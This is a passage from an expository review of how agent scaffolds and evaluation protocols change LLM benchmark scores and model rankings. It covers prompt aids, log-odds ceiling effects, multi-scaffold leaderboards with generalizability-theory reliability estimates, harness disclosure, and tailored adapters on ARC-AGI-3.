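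In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) found opposite effects by changing only the prompt. The test used eight questions about Hotelling's model of competition, in which two firms choose where to locate and what to charge. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini answered each question nine times per condition, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 10. GPT-5-mini was trained to reason at length before answering, but without any aid the two models scored similarly, averaging 6.25 and 6.55.

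Singh tried four aids, and these are the average changes in the grade:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a framework before solving | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| State principles, then predict, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Look for contradictions in the reasoning | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| Argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

The first aid helped the older model and hurt the newer one, while the second aid did the reverse. The evidence for the second result is stronger (*p* = 0.002, against 0.040 for the first). A strict correction for testing four aids would require a value below 0.0125, so the first result could be chance. The test also used only eight questions, all on one economic model.

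### Room for improvement

The gaps may be shrinking because an aid can help only when the model makes a mistake that the aid fixes. The GPT-5.4 results fit this explanation well, since reasoning removed many of the errors that commands had been preventing. Some developers use this difference in ability by having a strong model build the scaffold for a weak one.

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much the room for improvement varies between tasks. They asked 11 models to predict developments in research, first directly and then as agents that could search a frozen collection of earlier papers and data. Working as agents raised the models' average accuracy from near zero to about two thirds on questions about professors' later work, such as which professor wrote an anonymous paper, and by about 10 points on citation predictions. It barely changed their accuracy on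 predictions of benchmark scores, which was already near the maximum.

Much of the large gain may come from having the relevant information rather than from working step by step, because the direct version gave models no access to the professors' earlier papers. "Near zero" is also worse than guessing, since one of the question types offered five choices and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

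Room for improvement isn't enough for a scaffold to help, either. Predictions of which papers would win awards changed little on average when models worked as agents. Yet none of the 11 models got more than 34% of these right for papers published after the cutoff, even with up to 50 messages and a more detailed prompt. The earlier papers and award lists apparently didn't contain the information they needed.

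Even a strong model may still benefit from a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues mathematically that a model may be able to do every step of a procedure but not the whole procedure by itself. A scaffold that stores intermediate results and chooses the next call can then let the model do more than it could alone. As models improve, developers can also give them longer tasks, which may make a scaffold necessary again.

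### Interference with the model's own method

Limited room for improvement could explain why a scaffold stops helping a model, but not why it lowers the model's score. Singh's explanation is that GPT-5-mini already reasons before it answers, so a scaffold interferes by adding a second procedure that the model must reconcile with its own. Scaffold designers should therefore supply what a model lacks and avoid duplicating what it already does.

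This explanation fits the result for committing to a framework, but it is hard to test because it came after the results. Stating principles, making predictions and then deciding is also a reasoning procedure, yet it helped GPT-5-mini. Singh says this procedure organizes the model's reasoning rather than duplicating it. Unless we can tell in advance which aids organize reasoning and which duplicate it, either outcome is consistent with the theory.

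In *NewtonBench*, Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models used code to avoid arithmetic mistakes, while stronger ones used it to refine a formula before considering enough alternatives. GPT-5-mini devoted 69% of its code to fitting formulas, compared with 26% for GPT-4.1. Most of the effect appeared when models were allowed to run code just once. With code, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer phrases such as "what if", and its average output fell from 32,100 tokens to 17,700.

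That drop in output suggests Gemini stopped searching too soon, but this explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1, which lost 6.0 points while writing slightly more than before. Zheng and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. A better test would let the models use code for arithmetic but not for fitting, and check whether the losses disappear.

Other results make a simple rule about strong models unlikely. In *It's Not the Capability* (2026), which covers 432 runs, the strongest chat model did better with a light scaffold, but the strongest reasoning model did better with a strict one. This counts against the idea that models that reason on their own always need less outside structure. In *Proof of Time*, a more prescriptive prompt tended to help Claude models and had a neutral or slightly negative effect on GPT models, so the effect there varied by developer rather than by model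 strength.

### Ceiling effects and log-odds

Gains in percentage points also shrink as scores approach 100%, even if a scaffold eliminates the same share of each model's failures. Suppose a scaffold raises a weak model from 50% to 60% and a strong one from 94% to 96%. The weak model gained five times as many points, but the scaffold eliminated a third of the strong model's failures and only a fifth of the weak model's.

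Log-odds put the two gains on a scale with no upper limit. If *p* is the share of tasks solved, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The two gains are then:

- weak model: ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.41
- strong model: ln(0.96/0.04) − ln(0.94/0.06) ≈ 0.43

By this measure, the scaffold helped the strong model slightly more, though it multiplied both models' odds of success by about 1.5. The strong model's gain is harder to detect. With 500 separate tasks per score, its 2-point gain is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, while the weak model's 10-point gain is 3.2. A study could therefore find a significant effect only for the weak model, despite the similar change in odds.

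In the survey by Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified depending on the scaffold, a range of 20 points. The later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a range of 4.4 points. In log-odds, which adjust for the ceiling at 100%, the ranges are 0.83 and 0.24. With the older model's range in log-odds, the Opus scores would have run from 73.2% to about 86%, a range of 13 points. The ceiling therefore accounts for less than half of the narrowing. The rest could reflect better models, but the Opus figures also cover fewer scaffolds, and those may be more alike.

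A ceiling effect explains even less of the other results. Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Terra in Ramp's native scaffolds, so the two had similar room to fall. In the generic scaffold, however, Fable's log-odds dropped by 0.02 and Terra's by 0.44. In the Scale Labs study, dividing the cost per run by the cost per solved task gives success rates of about 14% to 17% for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, far below the maximum.

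Switching from percentages to log-odds can't remove the opposite effects either, because log-odds rise whenever the percentage rises. Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse with code on both scales. It started at 50.6%, where a ceiling has little influence, so interference is the more plausible explanation for its loss.

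## Can models be ranked under a single protocol?

A single protocol can rank models that are far apart in strength. For models of similar strength, it shows which one did better in that scaffold, and the order may change in another. *ShellBench* has examples of both, with 900 attempts for each pairing of model and scaffold. Among the eleven models that ran in all five scaffolds, differences between models account for 95.7% of the variation in average scores. Differences between scaffolds account for 0.4%, and the pairing of the two, together with chance, for 4.0%. GPT-6 Luna scored at most 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at least 55.4%, so Astra ranks above Luna in all five scaffolds.

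However, three different models took first place. Astra led in PI and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw. Some of these leads are a point or less and could be due to chance, but Astra beat Fable by 4.3 points in PI and trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code.

The expected correlation between the models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds is a rough measure of how well a ranking carries over from one scaffold to another. A standard calculation from the published averages gives 0.95 for all eleven models, 0.73 for the best five and no more than zero for the best three. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench grid, the same calculation gives 0.86 for all five models but 0.39 for the three strongest, GPT, Claude and GLM. These figures are imprecise because there are so few models. Still, a ranking from a single scaffold is least reliable among the top few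 models, and people mostly consult leaderboards to choose among those.

### Five ways to rank the same two models

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra ran the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in the same four scaffolds and in their native ones. These scores support at least five ranking rules, and each answers a different question:

| Rule | Claude | GPT | Leader | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands for both | 57.1% | 49.2% | Claude, by 7.9 | Which model does better in OpenHands? |
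| Another common scaffold for both | 30.2–41.3% | 52.4–60.3% | GPT, by 12.7 to 30.2 | Which does better in PI, DeepSeek Harness or openJiuwen? |
| Average of the four common scaffolds | 40.9% | 54.0% | GPT, by 13.1 | Which does better across a range of scaffolds? |
| Native scaffold for each | 49.2% | 55.6% | GPT, by 6.3 | Which company's product does better? |
| Best scaffold for each | 57.1% | 60.3% | GPT, by 3.2 | Which does better once each has a scaffold that suits it? |

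Claude leads only when all the models run in OpenHands. A team that already uses OpenHands can use this result to choose a model, but the result is poor evidence that Claude is better at terminal work.

An average across scaffolds suits someone who doesn't yet know which one they will use. The choice of weights hardly matters here, since OpenHands would need more than 70% of the weight before Claude came out ahead. But a different set of four scaffolds could produce a different ranking, and nobody has a complete list of scaffolds from which to draw a fair sample.

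Native scores are useful to a customer choosing between Claude Code and Codex. The customer may not care whether GPT's lead of four tasks comes from the model, the product or the fit between them.

Comparing each model's best score comes closest to measuring what the models can do, but the best of several scores tends to be too high because it partly reflects luck. If scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points between reruns, the best of five equally good scaffolds will look about 3.5 points better than it really is. Both models had five scaffolds to choose from, so the comparison is even, but GPT leads by only two tasks.

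Which model leads under each rule can also change with the task. On TUA-Bench, Claude leads by 4.2 points in OpenHands, by 5.2 in native scaffolds and by 2.5 on best scores. GPT leads in each of the other common scaffolds and by 2.3 points on the four-scaffold average. On ALE-CLI, GPT leads under all five rules.

### A leaderboard with several scaffolds

A leaderboard can reduce its dependence on one scaffold by testing models in several. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) set out to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Earlier published results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had scores for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

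Their evaluation harness keeps the grading separate from the scaffold. A scaffold only has to provide one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The harness runs the scaffold on rented machines, records every model call and its cost, and grades the result. The rest of the test therefore stays the same when the scaffold changes.

Only three of the nine benchmarks in the published analysis were run with two scaffolds, but their results show why a second is useful. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. On the other two, scaffolds designed for the benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose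 scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

Changing the scaffold can greatly change models' scores without changing their ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite this leaderboard's SWE-bench scores for two models. Moving from SWE-agent to the general-purpose scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points under each scaffold.

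### Measuring whether a ranking would hold

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses the leaderboard's data to estimate how well its rankings would hold with different tasks and scaffolds. It applies generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. When several examiners grade the same students, one who lowers every grade by the same amount doesn't change the students' order, but one who prefers a certain style of answer raises some students above others. The theory estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from the students, the questions, the examiners and each combination of these. In a test of agents, the models are the students, the tasks are the questions and the scaffolds are the examiners.

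Strictness corresponds to a scaffold's average effect, and preference to its interaction with the models. If models 1 and 2 both run in scaffold *a*, the difference between their scores is

(*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>) + (*I*<sub>1a</sub> − *I*<sub>2a</sub>),

where *M* is a model's own effect and *I* is its interaction with the scaffold. The scaffold's average effect cancels out because it adds the same amount to both scores. The interaction remains, and it can reverse the order if it is larger than the difference between the models.

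The reliability of a model ranking is then

*R* = *V*<sub>M</sub> / (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MT</sub>/*t* + *V*<sub>MA</sub>/*a* + *V*<sub>E</sub>/(*t* × *a*)),

where

- *V*<sub>M</sub> is the variance of the models' own effects, meaning how much they really differ on average over tasks and scaffolds
- *V*<sub>MT</sub> is the variance of the interaction between models and tasks, which is large if different models are good at different tasks
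- *V*<sub>MA</sub> is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds
- *V*<sub>E</sub> is everything left over, including differences between reruns
- *t* is the number of tasks, and *a* is now the number of scaffolds.

*R* ranges from 0 to 1 and is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the average scores they would get across all similar tasks and scaffolds. The formula assumes that every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds.

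With an endless supply of tasks, the two terms divided by *t* vanish, and *R* can rise no higher than

*V*<sub>M</sub> / (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MA</sub>/*a*).

Suppose the model variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 0.5. With one scaffold, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. With four scaffolds, it is 1/(1 + 0.5/4) ≈ 0.89. Adding tasks under one scaffold gives a more precise estimate of the models' performance with that scaffold, but no information about their performance with any other.

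This affects how to divide a fixed number of runs. Suppose also that *V*<sub>MT</sub> is 1 and *V*<sub>E</sub> is 3.3. With 100 runs per model, attempting 100 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.65, while attempting 50 tasks in each of two scaffolds gives 0.77.

### What the leaderboard's data show

Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 29,923 runs from the leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Because each run ends in success or failure, they estimated the variances in log-odds, so the reliabilities do not translate exactly into pass rates. The table gives their central estimates. A "fixed system" is one model in one scaffold, treated as a single thing to be ranked:

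| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Fixed systems | Models | Models, endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
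| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The benchmarks rank fixed systems very reliably, with reliability values from 0.94 to 0.99, but the values for ranking models range from 0.15 to 0.84. Both ranges come from the same runs. They differ because a good fit between a model and its scaffold counts as a real advantage when ranking systems but as error when ranking models. A buyer who will use exactly the tested system can therefore trust the ranking, but a researcher comparing models should not.

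Adding more tasks would improve reliability very little. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and an unlimited number would raise its reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest possible gain on any benchmark is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree about the models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947). The low value fits the split between Claude and OpenAI models in BrowserUse and SeeAct. The intervals do not overlap, which suggests that scaffolds matter more for some benchmarks than for others. But the Online Mind2Web interval is consistent with anything from almost no agreement to a moderate amount.

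The estimates are this uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and many models were not run in all of them. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models was run in both scaffolds. The scaffolds aren't a random sample either, since most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. For several benchmarks, the interval for the model variance reaches zero, so the data can't rule out that the models are equally good on average. The intervals are similarly wide when the theory is applied to safety scores in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), with reliability estimates between 0.00 and 0.58 in the sensitivity analyses.

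Reliability also depends on the models being compared. If they are nearly equal, *V*<sub>M</sub> is small and *R* is low, even on a well-made benchmark. A leaderboard that once separated weak models from strong ones can therefore become unreliable as its models converge, even if its tasks and scaffolds stay the same.

### Several benchmarks, and scores without a ranking

Determining which model is better at agent work in general takes more than one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set of runs.

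The study's estimates can also show what extra scaffolds would add. Putting its average value for each source of variation into the formula for several benchmarks gives these ceilings for endless tasks:

| | One scaffold | Four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Nine benchmarks | 0.76 | 0.90 |

These ceilings are rough because the interval for the interaction between models and scaffolds is wide. They suggest that a general leaderboard should add benchmarks before scaffolds, since a model's advantage on one kind of task adds even more error than its fit with one scaffold.

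Some outside evidence suggests that the pooled estimates measure something real. Hardy and colleagues compared them with rankings from four other agent benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the improvement was not clearly larger than chance would produce on any single benchmark.

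All these results concern the order of the models. A claim such as "this model solves 60% of the tasks" is harder to support, because the scaffold's average effect cancels only when models are compared. The move that lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 by 34 points each left their order unchanged but would have put both below many possible thresholds. Hardy and colleagues found that the leaderboard's scores were less reliable than its rankings on all nine benchmarks, and they conclude that its data can't support reliable absolute scores.

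### The same problem without any tools

Rankings can depend on the protocol even without an agent scaffold. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 settings. The settings vary how a question is asked and scored, without tools, memory or multiple steps. Twenty-four of them combine four prompt formats with six orders of the answer options, and in these the model writes its answer. In the other two, the software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

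The model gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89% depending on the setting. Four of the 12 models came first in at least one setting, and eight reached the top three. Mixtral-8x7b ranked 11th in the reference setting and first in another.

The ranking was more stable than it looks from the count of four winners. Two models took first place in 24 of the 26 settings, typically by 98 questions or more. The other two each won a single setting, by one question and by three, margins small enough to treat as ties.

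Parupudi also compared neighboring models on the leaderboard using only the questions that each model got either right in all 26 settings or wrong in all 26. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on one question, and in the other two the differences cancelled out. Parupudi concludes that the order of neighboring models depends on questions that a model gets right in some settings and wrong in others. But the filter is very strict, and for the four pairs that differed on one question, it left only 75 to 158 of the 3,679 questions, too few to separate models that differ by a few percent. Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally capable or that the benchmarks carry no information.

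Whether a model was scored on its written answer or on the option it rated most likely mattered more than the prompt format or the order of the options. Yet developers often fix the order of the options without reporting how they scored the answers. We can't infer the effect of agent scaffolds from the size of these effects, because scaffolds change what a model can do as well as how it gives its answer.

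### The case for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that scores from long agent tasks should not be used to compare models unless the scaffold is public. One of their examples is SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks on which six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard scaffold called SEAL. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest of these scores, but it scored 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the scaffold raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the spread between the six models. A reader who unknowingly compared one model's score in Claude Code with another's in SEAL could easily credit the scaffold's gain to the model.

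One proposal is to publish a "Harness Card" with each score. It would list the running environment and its budgets, the tools and their error messages, context management, the control loop with its retries, the logs, the checks on outputs, and permissions. Benchmarks could then either use one disclosed scaffold for all models or vary the scaffold deliberately and report how it interacts with the model. The second option requires at least two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, environment, grading, model settings and stopping rules held constant. An experiment of that minimum size can reveal an interaction, but it can't show whether the interaction is typical, because it measures only one.

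They tested their argument on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each configuration. The three scaffolds ranged from a minimal loop to one with retries, self-checks and rollback:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model ranked first under one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and that changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons.

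A high ratio was likely from the start, because the researchers chose three models with similar scores on an existing leaderboard and three scaffolds that were meant to differ. About 88% of the variation in the table comes from the scaffolds' average effect, which cancels when all models use the same scaffold. Three equally good models with random scores would produce 4.5 reversals on average, and the maximum with three scaffolds is six. Several of the leads are only half a point. The experiment therefore strongly supports disclosing the scaffold when scores come from different ones. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a common scaffold would rank these models wrongly, since they may be tied.

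Disclosure on a card can show readers why two scores aren't comparable, but it doesn't correct the scores. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a developer from trying several scaffolds and publishing the best result.

### The case for one common scaffold

Using one common scaffold costs less than using several, because each additional scaffold means running every model on every task again, and agent runs are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000. A leaderboard that used four scaffolds might have to cover fewer models or fewer tasks.

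A single protocol also gives every model the same tools, instructions and limits. A company can't raise its model's rank by spending more on its scaffold or by choosing the best of many attempts. When a new model scores higher than an old one in the same scaffold, the reason can't be a better scaffold.

Finally, a common scaffold makes results easier to repeat. Anyone can rerun a fixed version of an open scaffold, while products such as Claude Code and Codex change often. Even with a fixed scaffold, though, the model can vary. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name, and that some services ran compressed versions by default.

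The main objection to a single protocol is that the same conditions can still favor one model. OpenHands gave every model the same edit tool and the same rule about repeated errors, and the combination ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs. A mistake in a shared scaffold can also affect the whole ranking. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for when they discovered that a scaffold supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues add that a locked scaffold would hide real gains from better scaffolds, and that companies have commercial reasons not to adopt a shared one.

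A leaderboard could combine disclosure with a common scaffold, and add further scaffolds only where they might change the result. It could test every model in one public scaffold, chosen before anyone sees the scores, and then test only the leading models in several more. With ShellBench's 12 models and five scaffolds, testing every model in one scaffold and the top four models in the other four would take 12 + 4 × 4 = 28 model-scaffold pairings, instead of the 59 that the researchers tested. The top four models would have been the same whether the first round used OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex or Claude Code. If it had used PI, Muse Wonder Full would have replaced Gemini 4 Carbon, so the leaderboard would also need to admit models just below the cutoff to the second round.

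## Should each model get a scaffold tailored to it?

Some tailoring is usually worthwhile when using a model, especially if it makes the scaffold match how the developer trained the model to work. But a tailored score also reflects the effort that went into the tailoring, so comparing models also requires scores from a common scaffold. The two scores can differ widely. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

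### The same games in two setups

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the player can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score for a completed level depends on the number of moves:

*S* = (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *h* is the number of moves that a fairly efficient human tester needed on a first attempt, and *a* is the number the AI used. An unsolved level scores zero, later levels count more, and credit for beating the human is capped. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. A score of 70.3% could therefore mean that Astra failed some levels, or that it finished them all with about 19% more moves than the human baseline, so the score doesn't show what share of the levels Astra solved.

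The adaptation changes what the model remembers between moves. OpenAI developed it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long histories instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. These figures combine both changes, so they don't show how much each contributed.

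ARC Prize later built both features into what it calls a provider adapter. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it published results for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, on a set of games that it keeps unpublished (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard setup | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
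| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every level of effort. In the standard setup, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. That could be because a model that can't reason in private has to do so in its visible reply, which the standard setup keeps. Each figure comes from a single run, though, so the difference may be partly chance.

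This adapter fits the scaffold to a behavior that OpenAI trains into its models, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex. Nothing in it is specific to puzzle games, so there is little reason to think the benefit is limited to one benchmark. That makes this the easiest kind of tailoring to justify in a product.

The case for using it to compare models is weaker because the gains are so unequal. The standard scores below and Gemini's adapter score come from Faisal. The other two models' adapter scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. It doesn't label Fable's score as an adapter score, but the score is too high to be the standard one.

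| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable leads Astra by 10.9 points in the standard setup but trails it by 2.3 with the adapters. The adapters also bring Argon from 31 points behind Fable to almost level with it. The adapter scores are too close to the maximum to show much about which model is best, while the standard scores partly reflect how well each model performs without its usual memory.

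ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only a minimal interface and its own notes. It also notes that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which the standard setup prevents the models from doing. The adapter is closer to the human test in this respect.

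### Scaffolds built for the benchmark

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the official leaderboard didn't allow special scaffolds. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, except any that the developer ran out of view behind its API, the interface programs use to call a model. ARC Prize wanted to exclude systems overfitted to particular games, as well as systems overfitted to games of this type, for instance through ARC-AGI-3 strategies written into the scaffold. Scores from such systems went to a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't verify by default.

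To show how little a tuned score can mean, ARC Prize released a scaffold that gets 100% on all the public games. It replays human moves, so no model needs to understand anything.

Its other evidence is more mixed than ARC Prize suggests. Researchers at Duke University used three public games to build a scaffold that lets the model write Python code to search its own history of moves. ARC Prize then tried the scaffold on public games that the researchers hadn't been able to see. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it in a variant of a game called TR87, but 0.0% both ways in another game, BP35. ARC Prize concludes that gains from engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. The BP35 result supports that, but the gain carried over almost completely to the TR87 variant, which was also new to the researchers. A fairer conclusion is that a tailored scaffold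 can work very well on one new game and not at all on another, so a handful of games is a poor basis for judging it.

The idea behind the Duke scaffold has lasted. Alexis Fox, one of its developers, later won first place with co-authors in the competition's paper track. Their method stores everything the model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code. Systems built for the benchmark can also do well on games they haven't seen. ARC Prize scores the ARC-AGI-3 competition on private games, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in 2026 with 72.56%.

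Extra machinery doesn't always help. When ARC Prize announced an earlier round of prizes, it noted that one winning entry scored best with all of its extra machinery turned off. The entrant had also found that checks on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard scores.

ARC Prize now reports the standard and adapter results separately. Its testing policy also requires an outside submission's scores on the public and unpublished games to be within 15 points of each other. This check works best if people know which set is harder, but ARC Prize's launch paper describes the public games as easier, while the current policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, which fits the launch paper's description.

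The line between model and scaffold may also move. ARC Prize expects the most general ideas from scaffolds to end up behind the developers' APIs. This happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting method and became part of OpenAI's o1 model. A rule against special scaffolds will then allow a feature it used to exclude, only because the developer has moved it behind the API.

### Gains on tasks that played no part in the choice

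Yao and colleagues tested the simplest form of tailoring with their Harness-Bench results. They used some of the general tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then compared these choices with a single shared scaffold on the remaining tasks. Tailoring raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.53 to 2.73 points, but changed the mean score, which includes partial credit, by at most 0.14 points in either direction.

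Since agents fully completed about 26% of the general tasks, the gain means roughly a tenth more finished tasks. That might well be worthwhile for a company that can use only complete results, particularly if switching scaffolds is cheap, but a company that can use partly finished work would gain almost nothing on average. These are averages over ten models, and a badly matched pair, such as Qwen3.8-27B in Goose, could gain much more from a change.

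A scaffold can also be tailored to a type of task. In *Just a Wrapper?* (August 2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds made for particular benchmarks with the general-purpose scaffold of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using the leaderboard's data on 18 models. Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold made models both more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others, so tailoring a scaffold to the task doesn't ensure that it suits the model.

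In their strongest case, which isn't typical, a specialist scaffold can reach the same accuracy as a general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving would equal two years of progress. But the figure compares the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy with each scaffold, and the two may use different models. A specialist scaffold might let a cheap model match an expensive one, which saves money but doesn't mean that the same model became 100 times cheaper. This helps explain how Kapoor and colleagues, with data from the same leaderboard, could find the general-purpose scaffold cheaper in most direct comparisons.

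Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do, after adjusting for price and benchmark. But in ShellBench, nearly all of the variation came from the models. The price adjustment may explain part of the disagreement. Stronger models tend to cost more, so adjusting for price removes some of the difference between models. Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass and warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

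### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Tailoring a scaffold by hand takes time, but a strong model can write one for a weaker model. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested this on four social reasoning benchmarks, with questions about what a character believes or wants. In each run, a builder model such as Claude Opus 4.7 received 195 questions with answers. It could write any scaffold for a weaker model, test the scaffold on those questions, study the errors and revise. A person then ran the finished scaffold on a hidden test of 3,900 questions. The researchers repeated every setting three times, for 72 runs in total.

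The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score on the four benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.91. Every combination of builder and coding tool produced a gain, and builders did better when they reasoned longer. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger of the two target models, gained less.

Much of the improvement came from giving the weaker model less to do. Qian and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to ordinary code that did part of the reasoning, rules that sorted questions by type, and strict control of the answer format, and less to getting the model to reason longer or try more answers. This ranking is their judgment, not a measurement. A simple test would be to keep the code but replace the model's replies with random ones, which would show how much of the score the code can get alone.

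The clearest shortcut was on a benchmark called BigToM, where the best scaffolds used fixed rules to produce the answers. This can account for at most about 30% of GPT-5.4-mini's 0.42 gain in average score, assuming the model did at least as well as guessing before. Each BigToM question has two options, so the model's score there could rise by at most 0.5. BigToM makes up a quarter of the average, so it could add at most 0.5/4 = 0.125. Qian and colleagues regard the gains on the other three benchmarks as real help with reasoning, though code also handled part of those tasks.

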